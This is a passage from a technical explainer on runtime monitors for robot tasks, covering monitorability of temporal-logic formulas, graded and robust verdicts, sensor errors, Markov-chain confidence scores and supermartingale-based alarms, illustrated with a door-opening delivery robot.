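Monitors for common requirements are far smaller than the worst case. A monitor for "open within $D$ steps" needs $D+3$ states, one for each possible number of closed readings from 0 to $D$ and two for the final verdicts. The formula in the table needs 6 states. A 30-second deadline needs 33 states at one reading per second and 303 at ten, which is still tiny for a computer.

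### The earliest possible verdict

Bauer and colleagues prove that the finished monitor outputs exactly $[u \models \varphi]$ for every log $u$. It therefore reports true or false at the first step where every continuation of the log gives the same verdict. Some other monitors wait for an *informative* prefix, one that explains the violation through the parts of the formula as written. The formulas $G\,\neg\text{hit}$ and $G(\neg\text{hit} \lor X\,\text{false})$, where $X$ means "at the next step", describe the same executions, because "false" never holds. But a monitor that waits for an informative prefix reports a collision one step late for the second version. If the engineer writes $F\,\text{false}$ instead of $X\,\text{false}$, the monitor never reports the collision.

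A monitor can detect a violation before a deadline expires. Suppose one clause requires the door to open within 30 seconds, and another requires it to stay closed for 10 seconds after the gripper slips, so that the motor can cool. The gripper slips at second 20 with the door still closed. Opening the door by second 30 would break the cooling rule, and opening it later would miss the deadline. No continuation can satisfy both clauses, so a monitor for their conjunction outputs false at second 20, ten seconds before a timeout would. Two separate monitors would both remain inconclusive at that point, because each clause can still be satisfied on its own.

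This gain depends on the contract containing clauses that conflict after a slip. If the contract contains only the deadline, a monitor that makes no assumptions about the system waits until second 30, as a timeout does.

### Ugly prefixes and monitorability

The monitor can stop after a good or bad prefix because no later event can change its verdict. It can also stop when no finite continuation of the log can lead to a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues call such a log an *ugly prefix*. A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix.

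For $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{open})$, even the empty log is ugly. For other formulas, the log can become ugly only during the run. Bollig lists $X\,p \lor G\,F\,p$ as an example. With "open" for $p$, it requires the door to be open at step 1 or to be open infinitely often. If the door is open at step 1, the verdict is true. If it is closed, the log becomes ugly because no later events can produce a verdict of true or false.

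Bauer and colleagues measured how often this problem arises in specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had collected in a survey of practical use. Of the 447 entries, 108 were labelled LTL, and 97 of these were usable formulas. For 43 of the 97, the monitor had a single, inconclusive state. Another passage of the article gives 44, but 43 agrees with the 54 monitorable formulas that remained. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) also reports 43, or 44.3%. All the monitors were small, with at most six states, but the 43 formulas could not be monitored because no finite log could show whether they were satisfied or violated.

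Monitorability guarantees that some continuation of a run produces a verdict, but the actual run may never produce one. $F\,\text{open}$ is monitorable because a closed door can always still open, and the monitor reaches a verdict only if it does. If the robot is permanently stuck, the monitor outputs question marks forever, just as it does for an unmonitorable formula.

An endless series of question marks means different things for different formulas. For $G\,\neg\text{hit}$, it would mean that the robot never hit the frame, so the formula holds, while for $F\,\text{open}$, it would mean that the door never opened, so the formula fails. For $F\,p \lor G\,r$, such as "eventually open the door, or keep calling for help forever", it could mean either. Bollig classifies this form as monitorable, although it is neither a safety property nor a property whose every satisfaction can be confirmed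 from a finite log.

Adding a clause can also make a non-monitorable formula monitorable without revealing anything about progress. For example, $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{open})$ becomes monitorable when combined with "never hit the frame". Every log without a collision can then continue with one, which would be a bad prefix, so the combined contract has no ugly prefix. But its monitor can react only to collisions, so it never flags a robot that ignores every request without touching the frame. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) give an extreme version in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*. If the alphabet contains one extra symbol that the property forbids, a three-state monitor that only waits for this symbol makes any property monitorable. They call such a monitor "in some sense" useless. An engineer should therefore test each clause of a subtask contract separately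 for monitorability.

For a single clause with a small monitor, the test is easy and consists of building the minimised monitor and looking for an inconclusive state that it can never leave. In general, the test requires a lot of computation. Diekert and colleagues place its difficulty for LTL formulas between that of problems that need polynomial memory and that of problems that need exponential memory, and leave the exact answer open.

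### Presumably true, presumably false

A fallback often has to act before the log determines whether a property is satisfied or violated. For example, a technician who wants to swap the robot's battery may need to know whether this would interrupt an unanswered request. The three-valued monitor for $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{open})$ outputs a question mark whether or not a request is pending.

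RV-LTL, a logic by Bauer and colleagues, keeps the final verdicts of LTL3 but splits the inconclusive verdict in two. When LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL evaluates the formula as if the log were complete. The verdict is *presumably true* if the formula comes out true, and *presumably false* otherwise. In these inconclusive cases, $F\varphi$ is presumably false if $\varphi$ has not yet occurred, and $G\varphi$ is presumably true if nothing has violated $\varphi$ so far. The monitor computes the verdict by running an LTL3 monitor and a monitor for complete logs side by side.

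On the log above, the request formula is presumably false from step 0 to step 3, presumably true at steps 4 and 5, and presumably false again at step 6. The technician can swap the battery at step 5 without leaving a request unanswered.

The refinement is much less useful as a stall alarm. The verdict for $F\,\text{open}$ is "presumably false" from the start of every attempt because the door starts closed, so a fallback that reacted to this verdict would immediately abort every healthy attempt. The monitor could instead measure how long the verdict has been "presumably false", but that is again a timeout, with the same trade-offs in choosing its length.

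The word "presumably" is also misleading, since RV-LTL involves no probability or prediction. The verdict can depend on how the engineer writes the formula. "The door is open now or at the next step" can be written as $\text{open} \lor X\,\text{open}$ or as $\neg(\neg\text{open} \land X\,\neg\text{open})$, where $\land$ means "and". Both versions describe the same infinite executions. After a single state with the door closed, RV-LTL treats any claim about a next step as false, because the log contains no next step. The first version is then presumably false and the second presumably true. Bauer and colleagues offer a second, weak next-step operator, which counts as true at the end of a log, but the engineer has to choose correctly which operator to use.

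Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider point out a more serious defect in RV-LTL, which can output "presumably true" after every step of an execution that violates the formula. For example, suppose a robot must eventually settle on one of two corridors, $F\,G\,\text{left} \lor F\,G\,\text{right}$, but switches its chosen corridor at every step. If the log ended at any given step, the robot would have settled on the corridor it chose last, so the verdict is always "presumably true" even though the robot never settles. Morgenstern and colleagues instead tailor the truth values to each class of property, rather than using a single pair for all of them.

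### Robust verdicts

Mascle and colleagues refine the verdict in another direction, by asking how badly an execution violates a formula. They build on robust LTL, a version of the logic in which "always $\varphi$" has four grades. Each grade is one bit of the verdict, ordered from the strictest to the weakest:

$$G\varphi, \qquad F\,G\varphi, \qquad G\,F\varphi, \qquad F\varphi.$$

The four bits indicate, in order, whether $\varphi$ holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. An infinite execution in which $\varphi$ fails only at the start gets the value 0111, and one in which $\varphi$ never holds gets 0000. A monitor reads only a finite log, so it follows the LTL3 rule and outputs 0, 1 or ? for each bit.

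In the paper's example, a drone must always fly stably but takes off in strong wind. The LTL3 monitor outputs false at the first wobble and stays there. The robust monitor outputs 0??? while the drone wobbles and 0??1 once it has stabilised. From 0??1, the fallback can determine that the violation was not total, but not whether the drone is stable *now*, because the output remains 0??1 even if the drone starts to wobble again and never recovers. The two middle bits depend on the infinite future, and no finite log can determine them for this formula.

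Robust LTL also changes what happens when an assumption in a contract fails. Suppose a contract guarantees that the robot never hits the frame, provided that nobody ever touches the door. In ordinary LTL, a single touch voids the guarantee. In robust LTL, if the touches eventually stop, the contract holds in full only if the collisions eventually stop too.

All 97 formulas from the survey are monitorable in the robust sense, including the 43 that are not monitorable in the ordinary sense. For 76 of the 97, the robust monitor has more distinct outputs than the ordinary one. The robust monitors are still small. None had more than eight states, and for the 54 formulas that both methods can monitor, they were on average about 1.5 times as large as the ordinary ones. But the robust definition of monitorability is weaker. It requires only that it always remains possible for at least one of the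 four bits to settle, and that bit may carry no information about a stall.

The request formula shows how little one bit can mean. Mascle and colleagues work out its four grades in the journal version of their article. The weakest holds if there is at least one moment at which either no request arrives or the door opens then or later. On the log above, this bit settles at step 1, simply because no request arrives in that second:

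| Step | Event | Three-valued | Four-valued | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request, door closed | ? | presumably false | ???? |
| 1–3 | door closed | ? | presumably false | ???1 |
| 4–5 | door opens, then closes | ? | presumably true | ???1 |
| 6 | request, door closed | ? | presumably false | ???1 |

The robust output would be the same if the door had never opened. For the one-off obligation $F\,\text{open}$, the robust monitor adds nothing. Its grades come from "always" and a related operator, "release", and this formula contains neither, so the output jumps from ???? to 1111 when the door opens. The four-valued verdict is therefore more useful for stall detection, because it at least shows whether an obligation is pending. The robust verdict suits prohibitions that a robot may break briefly and then obey again.

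### When the propositions are wrong

Everything so far assumes that "open" is true in the log exactly when the door is open. The delivery robot uses a hinge sensor to detect whether the door is open. Suppose instead that a neural network judges this from each camera image and mistakes a closed door for an open one in 1% of images, independently each time.

The monitor for $F\,\text{open}$ outputs true at the first such mistake. If an attempt is stuck for the full 30 seconds and the camera takes one image per second, the probability of at least one mistake in 31 images is $1 - 0.99^{31}$, or 27%. At ten images per second, the probability rises to 95%, so the monitor reports success on nearly every stuck attempt.

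False readings also affect healthy attempts. If the door opens in any given second with probability 0.1, as in the earlier timeout example, and the camera takes one image per second, a false reading comes before the real opening in $0.009/0.109$, or about 8%, of attempts. The next policy would then drive the robot at a closed door.

Bollig proves that a verdict of true or false stays the same under all further observations, so it is safe to switch the monitor off once it reaches one. But if a wrong input caused the verdict, no later image can correct it. The monitor is also guaranteed to give its verdict as early as possible, which makes the problem worse because a single wrong reading can decide the verdict.

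The damage an error does depends on its direction and on the formula. If the network misses an open door, the monitor for $F\,\text{open}$ waits for the next image. If the formula has a deadline, a miss in the last image before it can produce a final and wrong "false". For $G\,\neg\text{hit}$, a single falsely detected collision makes the verdict "false" for the rest of the run. The request formula has no final verdicts, but errors can still mislead its four-valued monitor. A false "open" changes the verdict to "presumably true", and it stays that way until the next request, even if the network correctly sees a closed door in later images, because the request already counts as answered.

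The obvious remedy is to demand several readings in a row, for example with the formula

$$F(\text{open} \land X\,\text{open} \land X\,X\,\text{open}).$$

If the camera takes ten images per second and mistakes are independent, the probability of a false success in 30 seconds falls from 95% to at most 0.03%, and a true success takes only 0.2 seconds longer to confirm. But mistakes in consecutive images of the same door are not independent. A reflection that causes one mistake will probably cause another a tenth of a second later, so the real improvement may be much smaller. A second sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a switch in the door frame, is a better check than more images from the same camera.

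A network can also abstain when it is unsure. Bollig's theory covers monitors that observe only some of the propositions. Such a monitor gives a final verdict only if all executions compatible with its observations agree on it. An engineer can treat an abstention as a missing value, so that a blocked camera leads to an inconclusive verdict instead of a wrong one. However, the theory does not cover incorrect observations, such as a closed door reported as open.

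Some errors come from the choice of propositions, so better perception does not remove them. If the robot loads two parcels and then delivers only one, that delivery satisfies the obligation for both under $G(\text{loaded} \rightarrow F\,\text{delivered})$. The engineer needs a separate proposition for each parcel. If "open" means that the hinge has moved at all, $F\,\text{open}$ receives the final verdict true once the door is a few centimetres ajar, even though the robot cannot fit through the gap.

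## Graded verdicts for obligations without a deadline

A three-valued monitor for "open the door whenever someone asks" outputs a question mark forever, whether the robot is working well or has broken down. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) treat this question mark as the absence of a truth value, so it doesn't indicate where the execution is heading.

To grade an obligation that has no deadline, a monitor needs an assumption about the system as well as a numeric verdict. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) studies requirements whose value is a quantity, such as a response time. A finite log can be used to prove that the longest response time is at least 40 seconds, because no later event can shorten a wait that has already happened. But it can't be used to prove anything about the long-run average, because the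 rest of the execution could still move that average to any value.

### Assumptions that make failure visible

Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, let the engineer exclude executions that the system cannot produce. Let $K$ be the set of executions that remain possible. A log $u$ that $K$ allows refutes a property $P$ under $K$ if

$$\forall \sigma:\ \ u\sigma \in K \ \Rightarrow\ u\sigma \notin P,$$

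and it confirms $P$ under $K$ if every such $u\sigma$ satisfies $P$. The property is monitorable under $K$ if every log that $K$ allows has a finite continuation, also allowed by $K$, that confirms or refutes $P$.

Their main example has the same form as $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{open})$. Suppose the engineer knows that if a second request arrives before the door has opened for the first, the door will never open again. In the log from the previous section, the last request came at step 6. If another comes at step 9 while the door is still closed, the monitor can output false.

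This verdict is final, so the assumption has to be right. If a person repeats the request while the robot is still reaching for the handle, the monitor reports a permanent failure seconds before the door opens. The assumption also leaves some failures undetected. If the robot breaks down after step 6 and nobody repeats the request, the verdict stays inconclusive forever.

A stronger assumption can make a property unmonitorable. As the previous section showed, a recurring obligation combined with "never hit the frame" is monitorable only because a collision could refute it. If the engineer assumes that the robot never hits the frame, no log can refute or confirm the combined property. A stricter condition, which goes back to Henzinger's 1992 article, avoids this problem. It requires every violation to have a bad prefix under the assumption, and a property that meets it under one assumption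 also meets it under every stronger one.

Henzinger and Saraç also construct assumptions automatically from the property, but their constructions are useless for "always eventually $A$". One produces the assumption that the obligation is met, another the assumption that it isn't, and a third excludes every execution. They prove that if an assumption allows all the executions that meet this obligation and at least one that doesn't, some violation has no bad prefix. A useful assumption therefore has to exclude some executions that meet the obligation.

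A maximum gap between deliveries is such an assumption. Suppose a robot that will keep delivering parcels never goes more than $n$ steps without a delivery. This excludes executions in which deliveries continue forever at ever longer intervals. After more than $n$ steps without a delivery, the monitor can output false, as an inactivity timer with an allowance of $n$ would. If a maximum gap exists but nobody knows its value, every finite log is inconclusive again, because the current wait may still be shorter than $n$.

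### A score that decays between visits

Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, handle the unknown gap with a score that converges to the right answer. Their monitor keeps a score $w$, which starts at 1, and a decay rate $\alpha$, which starts at a value $\alpha_0$ between 0 and 1. The engineer chooses $\alpha_0$ and a fixed factor $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1. At each step the monitor updates both numbers:

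$$(w,\ \alpha)\ \leftarrow\ \begin{cases} (1,\ \lambda\alpha) & \text{if } A \text{ holds now},\\ ((1-\alpha)\,w,\ \alpha) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each visit to $A$ resets the score to 1 and slows its later decay. Suppose $A$ means "the robot has just delivered a parcel", the monitor reads the log once a minute, and the engineer chooses $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the robot delivers nothing in its first 28 minutes, the score falls to $0.8^{28}$, or 0.002. After three deliveries, $\alpha$ is 0.025, so 28 idle minutes lower the score only to $0.975^{28}$, or 0.49.

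| Deliveries so far | $\alpha$ | Score after 28 idle minutes | Idle minutes until the score is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 91 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.99 | 11,789 |

Krishna and colleagues prove that the score converges to 1 if $A$ occurs infinitely often and to 0 if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that, when $A$ keeps occurring forever, some constant $n$ limits the gaps between occurrences, though the monitor doesn't use the value of $n$. After $k$ occurrences the decay rate is $\lambda^k\alpha_0$, so the score stays at or above $(1-\lambda^k\alpha_0)^n$ until the next one, and this bound approaches 1 as $k$ grows. If $A$ stops occurring, the decay rate stops changing, and the score shrinks by the same factor at every step.

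An appendix extends the theorem to gaps that grow more slowly than exponentially. The theorem's wording measures this growth against time, but the proof measures it against the number of visits. These measures differ when, for example, deliveries come at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the gaps are proportional to the time elapsed but double with each visit. With $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the score repeatedly falls to about 0.82 before the next delivery. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it falls closer to 0 each time, even though the deliveries never stop.

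### Why the score is not a probability

Krishna and colleagues call $w$ a likelihood score, but it is not the probability that the robot will keep delivering. It depends heavily on $\alpha_0$ and $\lambda$, which the engineer picks freely. The convergence theorem covers both the settings above and those in Krishna and colleagues' experiments, $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. For the log with three deliveries and 28 idle minutes, the settings above give 0.49 and theirs would give 0.000003.

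If $\alpha$ equals the rate at which a healthy robot delivers, the score can be read as the share of healthy waits that last at least this long. But like a timeout's false-alarm rate, it does not account for how common breakdowns are. It also returns to 1 after every delivery, even one that drained the battery.

An alarm at a fixed threshold, such as $w < 0.1$, works like an inactivity timer whose allowance (listed in the last column of the table) grows by a factor of roughly $1/\lambda$ with each visit. A healthy robot that delivers at a rate of 0.1 per minute has no upper limit on the time between deliveries, but its longest waits grow so slowly that the allowance soon exceeds nearly all of them. Over an endless run of this robot, the alarm would produce only about 0.4 false alarms on average, whereas Chandra and Toueg's growing timeout would keep producing them indefinitely.

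The drawback is that the detection delay grows as the robot makes more deliveries. If the robot breaks down after three deliveries, the alarm comes 91 minutes later. If it breaks down after ten, the alarm takes more than eight days. A monitor of this kind cannot avoid this growth. If $\alpha$ stopped shrinking, regular long gaps between deliveries would push the score down to the same low value before each delivery, and the score would not converge to 1.

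An engineer can give up convergence and set a minimum for $\alpha$. With a minimum of 0.025, the alarm comes after at most 91 idle minutes. Once $\alpha$ has reached the minimum, about one in 14,600 healthy waits triggers a false alarm. The result is an ordinary inactivity timer with shorter allowances at the start, which is probably the better choice for a robot that somebody has to repair.

Krishna and colleagues use the score to guide decisions rather than to trigger an alarm. In one of their examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot must visit every room again and again, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot has a precomputed strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, and the scores determine how often it picks each strategy. Suppose that after 1,000 steps the first door scores 0.95, the second scores 0.1, and a separate monitor for "either door" scores 0.95. The robot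 then picks the strategy for "only the first door" about 90% of the time. If the second door opens after all, its score jumps back to 1, so a misleading score delays the robot but doesn't make it abandon the room for good.

In simulations on 12 small benchmarks, the probability of picking the right strategy took 72 to 274 steps on average to rise above 0.99 and stay there. These figures describe the whole adaptive strategy, which has to choose among several sets of assumptions, so they are not detection delays for a single monitor.

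### The most likely Markov chain

The decaying score uses only the times of the visits. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, also uses the states in between. He assumes that the system is a *Markov chain*, meaning that the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and never change. The chain must have finitely many states, and the engineer must know a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. The monitor needs no other information about the chain and works as follows.

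1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the log, and pair each state of the system with the automaton's current state. If the automaton already settles the formula, output the same final verdict as a three-valued monitor.
2. If the current pair has not occurred before, output "?".
3. Otherwise, build a chain from exactly the pairs and transitions in the log, with the observed frequencies as probabilities. Fischer proves that no other chain makes the log more probable.
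4. Find the final loop, the set of connected states that this chain cannot leave. There is exactly one, because the log is a single path. With probability 1, an execution of the chain enters the loop and visits all its states again and again, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0 or 1. Output false or true accordingly.

The verdict comes with a confidence score based on a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the log is under two explanations. Let $m$ be the number of times the log has left the least-left state of the final loop. Then

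$$\text{confidence} \;=\; \left(\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}\right)^{m}.$$

If the verdict is wrong, the real system must have an exit from the loop that doesn't yet appear in the log. This exit starts at one of the loop's states and has probability at least $p_{\min}$. The execution has left that state at least $m$ times by other transitions, and each time the probability of missing the exit was at most $1-p_{\min}$. The log is therefore less probable under any chain with such an exit than under the most likely chain, by at least the factor in the formula. Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without limit.

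### A trapped robot and a timeout

Suppose the door robot approaches at second 0 and then cycles through reach, grip and slip, spending one second in each state. The formula is $F\,\text{open}$, and $p_{\min}$ is 0.1. The last column of the table shows the evidence from the timeout discussed earlier, measured as how many times more probable the log is for a stuck attempt than for a healthy one.

| Second | Fischer's verdict | $m$ | Fischer's confidence | Timeout's ratio |
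|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ? | – | – | 1.4 |
| 4 | false | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 28 | false | 9 | 2.6 | 19 |
| 85 | false | 28 | 19 | 7,750 |
| 133 | false | 44 | 103 | 1.2 million |

The verdict becomes false at second 4, as soon as the robot reaches for the handle again. A healthy robot that slips once gets the same verdict, so a fallback should wait for the confidence to rise.

Evidence that the robot is trapped accumulates much faster under the timeout because the timeout rests on a stronger assumption, that a healthy robot has a 10% chance of success every second. Fischer's bound allows for a loop with an exit from only one of its three states, which gives the robot that chance only once every three seconds. If 5% of attempts are trapped and the rest have exactly one such exit, a robot that has not succeeded by second 28 has a 12% probability of being trapped, compared with 50% under the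 timeout's assumption.

Fischer's monitor does better when a healthy attempt is long. A robot that carries a parcel across a large hall keeps reaching new positions, so the monitor outputs "?" for as long as the crossing takes, whereas a 28-second timeout would abort the attempt. The monitor can also detect a robot that shuttles between two corridors, because its positions repeat. Nav2's progress checker misses this behavior.

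Large loops take longer to recognise because the robot has to leave every state in the loop many times. Fischer showed this in a simulation that estimated how often a chain satisfies a formula. One method stopped each run at a confidence of 100, and the other gave every run the same number of steps. The confidence-based method reached the correct value much faster when the loop was small, but it lost efficiency when the loop was large because single runs used too many of the total steps.

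### Applying both monitors to learned policies

The states of a learned policy rarely repeat. Two camera images of the same door differ in thousands of pixels, and joint angles differ in their last digits. If the log contains these raw values, every state is new and Fischer's monitor outputs "?" forever. The engineer therefore has to group similar states into cells.

Coarse cells can hide progress. Suppose a stiff latch gives way by a millimetre with each pull and opens at the fiftieth. With only the cells "reach", "grip" and "slip", the attempt looks like a loop, and the confidence that the door will never open passes 100 at the forty-fourth pull. The Markov assumption fails because the chance of success depends on how far the latch has moved, which the cells leave out. Fischer requires complete information about the state and leaves partial information to future work.

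Fine cells make the monitor slow. If small variations spread the same loop over 300 cells, a confidence of 100 requires at least 44 exits from each, which takes 13,200 seconds, or 3 hours and 40 minutes. One new cell also undoes most of the evidence. The verdict returns to "?" when the robot enters it. When the robot goes back to the old loop, the monitor counts the new cell as part of the loop, with only one exit recorded, and the confidence drops to 1.1 however long the robot has been stuck.

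The minimum probability is an even bigger problem. Nobody knows the smallest chance that a neural network will try something different on its next attempt, and it cannot be determined from test data. If a thousand recorded slips include no escape, the chance of escape is probably below about 0.3%. That is an upper bound, but the monitor needs a lower bound. If the engineer assumes 0.1 but the true chance is 0.01 per pass, 64% of healthy attempts are still in the loop after 44 passes, and the monitor wrongly reports a confidence above 100 that they will fail. Fischer shows that without a positive lower bound the confidence would always be 1, which is no evidence. The only easy case is a fully deterministic system, where $p_{\min}$ is 1 and a single exact repetition of the complete state proves that the robot is in a loop.

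A monitor doesn't need $p_{\min}$ if it may restart the system. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) describes monitors that reset a finite chain whenever the current run looks suspect. If success is possible, then with probability 1 the resets eventually stop and the last run satisfies the property. However, the last reset can come very late when the probability of success or of some transition is small, or when the loops are large. The guarantee doesn't apply if the door is locked, because success is then impossible.

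None of these convergence results bounds the detection delay. A monitor that output 1 for the first million steps and then switched to Krishna and colleagues' score would satisfy the same theorem, but the delivery robot's battery would run out long before the switch.

For a one-off obligation such as opening the door, the score is no better than a timeout. No visit comes before the door opens, so $\alpha$ never changes and the score after $t$ seconds is $(1-\alpha_0)^t$. The engineer could count smaller signs of progress as visits, but a robot that keeps pushing the door ajar would reset the score, just as it would reset an inactivity timer. Each push would also make the monitor slower to react when the robot stops.

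## Ranking functions checked at every step

An engineer can use a number that must fall by a fixed amount at every step until the robot reaches its goal to limit how long the robot can be stuck before the monitor's verdict shows it. The convergence theorems for graded verdicts provide no such limit.

### Why a steady fall forces arrival

Suppose the delivery robot has to drive 10 metres to the door and shortens its remaining route by at least 25 centimetres every second. It must then arrive within 40 seconds. A *ranking function* generalises the remaining route. It gives every state $s$ a number $V(s) \ge 0$, and there is a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every step from a state $s$ outside the goal to a next state $s'$ satisfies

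$$V(s') \le V(s) - \varepsilon.$$

If the robot has taken $n$ steps and each of them started outside the goal, then

$$0 \;\le\; V(s_n) \;\le\; V(s_0) - n\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \le V(s_0)/\varepsilon.$$

The fixed amount matters. A robot that halves its remaining distance every second gets closer at every step and never arrives.

No finite log can refute the requirement "eventually reach the door". The ranking condition replaces it with a claim about each pair of consecutive states, so a log that ends with $V$ falling too little is a bad prefix. Like a deadline, this condition is stricter than the original requirement, but its alarm can come much earlier than a deadline's. If the robot stands still, $V$ stays the same and the alarm comes after one step. If the robot loops, it returns to a state with the same $V$, so $V$ must fail to fall at some step during the first lap. A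 monitor that tracks the length of the remaining route therefore flags the shuttling robot, which Nav2's checker misses, when it first turns back.

The robot therefore either arrives or triggers an alarm within 40 seconds. This follows from arithmetic on the logged values alone, even if nobody has proved that $V$ is a ranking function. Without that proof, however, a robot that is working well may also take a step on which $V$ does not fall, which would trigger a false alarm.

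### A fall on average

Wheels slip and grippers lose their hold, so few real policies make progress on every step. A *ranking supermartingale* only has to fall on average:

$$E[V(s') \mid s] \;\le\; V(s) - \varepsilon \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ outside the goal}.$$

*A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) traces the idea to Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) and to Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns (2015), who used it to prove that programs with random choices terminate.

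The argument for arrival barely changes. Let $\tau$ be the arrival time. Adding up the average falls over the first $n$ steps, and stopping at the goal, gives

$$0 \;\le\; E[V(s_{\min(\tau,n)})] \;\le\; V(s_0) - \varepsilon\,E[\min(\tau,n)].$$

Therefore $E[\min(\tau,n)] \le V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ for every $n$, so the average arrival time $E[\tau]$ is also at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$. Because this average is finite, the probability of never arriving is zero. If $V$ cannot drop below some number $K$, the bound becomes $(V(s_0)-K)/\varepsilon$, as in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016).

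The bound now applies to the average over many attempts, and a single healthy attempt can take much longer.

The expected remaining time is always a ranking supermartingale, because it falls by exactly one per step on average. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) uses it to show that a system with finitely many states has a ranking supermartingale if and only if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The door policy from the discussion of timeouts gets stuck in 5% of attempts, so it has no ranking supermartingale that covers all its states. It does have one for the attempts that don't get stuck, with $V = 10$ while the door is closed and $V = 0$ once it is open.

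Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use a robot on a hill as their running example. The robot starts at position 10 and stops when it reaches position 1. Each step takes it forward by 0.01 or makes it slip back by 0.01. On flat ground it slips with probability 0.25, so it advances by 0.005 per step on average. The position itself is then a ranking supermartingale with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and the average journey takes $9/0.005 = 1{,}800$ steps. Between positions 7 and 3 there may be a slope, which makes slips more likely. The probability of a slip at position $x$ is

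$$\tfrac14 + a\,b(x), \qquad b(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - |x-5|/2\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the strength of the hill and position 5 is its steepest point.

### Checking single steps

A *certificate* is a function of the state that proves a property of the whole system if it meets certain conditions at every state. Ranking functions and ranking supermartingales are both certificates. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents a monitor that checks such conditions at each state it observes. Its certificate for progress is a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and decreases whenever the system is outside the goal. The function need not decrease by a fixed amount, so it proves that the system converges to the goal but gives no arrival time.

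The monitor estimates the rate of change from two successive observations,

$$\frac{V(x_{n+1}) - V(x_n)}{t_{n+1} - t_n},$$

and reports a violation if the result is zero or positive outside the goal. It needs no model of the system, only the observed states and the function $V$.

Yu and colleagues monitored a Lyapunov function on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. Both the policy and the function were neural networks. The function was supposed to keep falling, but it did so only 83.13% of the time. The researchers collected 3,000 violations from 25,000 flights and retrained both networks on them, which raised the figure to 91.32%. At that rate, a flight with 1,200 observations still contains about 100 violations, so an alarm at the first one would interrupt practically every flight.

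They also assume that the system is deterministic, so one bad step is conclusive because the same state always leads to the same next state. They leave random systems to future work. The hill robot on flat ground shows why the direct check fails when steps are random. A healthy journey needs at least 900 steps, and the chance that none of them is a slip is below $10^{-100}$. The direct check would therefore flag every healthy attempt, usually within the first few steps. Tolerating a fixed number of slips doesn't help much, since a healthy journey contains about 450.

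### Betting on the next step

Giacobbe and colleagues solve this with a monitor that places imaginary bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and repeats four operations.

1. It chooses a *stake* $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, using only what it has observed so far.
2. It observes the next state and computes a *score*, $W = \bigl(V(s') - V(s) + \varepsilon\bigr)/B$. The score is positive if $V$ fell by less than $\varepsilon$. The constant $B$ is large enough that the score can never be less than $-1$.
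3. It multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda W$.
4. It raises an alarm if its wealth has reached $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm probability that the engineer is willing to accept.

As long as the certificate's condition holds, the average score is zero or negative, so no way of choosing the stakes can make the wealth grow on average. *Ville's inequality* turns this into a guarantee. For wealth $M_n$ that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average,

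$$\Pr(\text{there is an } n \text{ with } M_n \ge 1/\delta) \;\le\; \delta.$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches $1/\delta$. If this happens with probability $q$, its average final wealth is at least $q/\delta$. That average cannot exceed 1, so $q$ is at most $\delta$. The bound covers a whole run of any length, whereas a test that allows 5% false alarms at each check would raise a false alarm on nearly every long run.

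For the hill robot, $B = 0.02$ is enough. A slip then scores $+0.75$ and a forward step scores $-0.25$. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On flat ground the average factor is $0.25 \times 1.375 + 0.75 \times 0.875 = 1$, so the bet is fair. With $\delta = 0.05$, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, and ten slips in a row are enough to get there.

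The logarithm of the wealth shows how long an alarm typically takes, because each step adds to it:

| Slip probability | Average change in log-wealth per step | Steps to alarm from wealth 1 | Steps to alarm after 600 healthy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (healthy) | −0.021 | – | – |
| 0.35 | +0.025 | 121 | 621 |
| 0.50 | +0.092 | 32 | 166 |
| 0.75 | +0.205 | 15 | 75 |

The values in the last column are much larger because a fair bet still loses wealth in a typical run. The average wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs gain a lot. The robot needs about 600 healthy steps to get from position 10 to the foot of the hill. By then the log-wealth has fallen by about 12, and at a slip probability of 0.75 the monitor needs about 60 extra steps to recover that loss.

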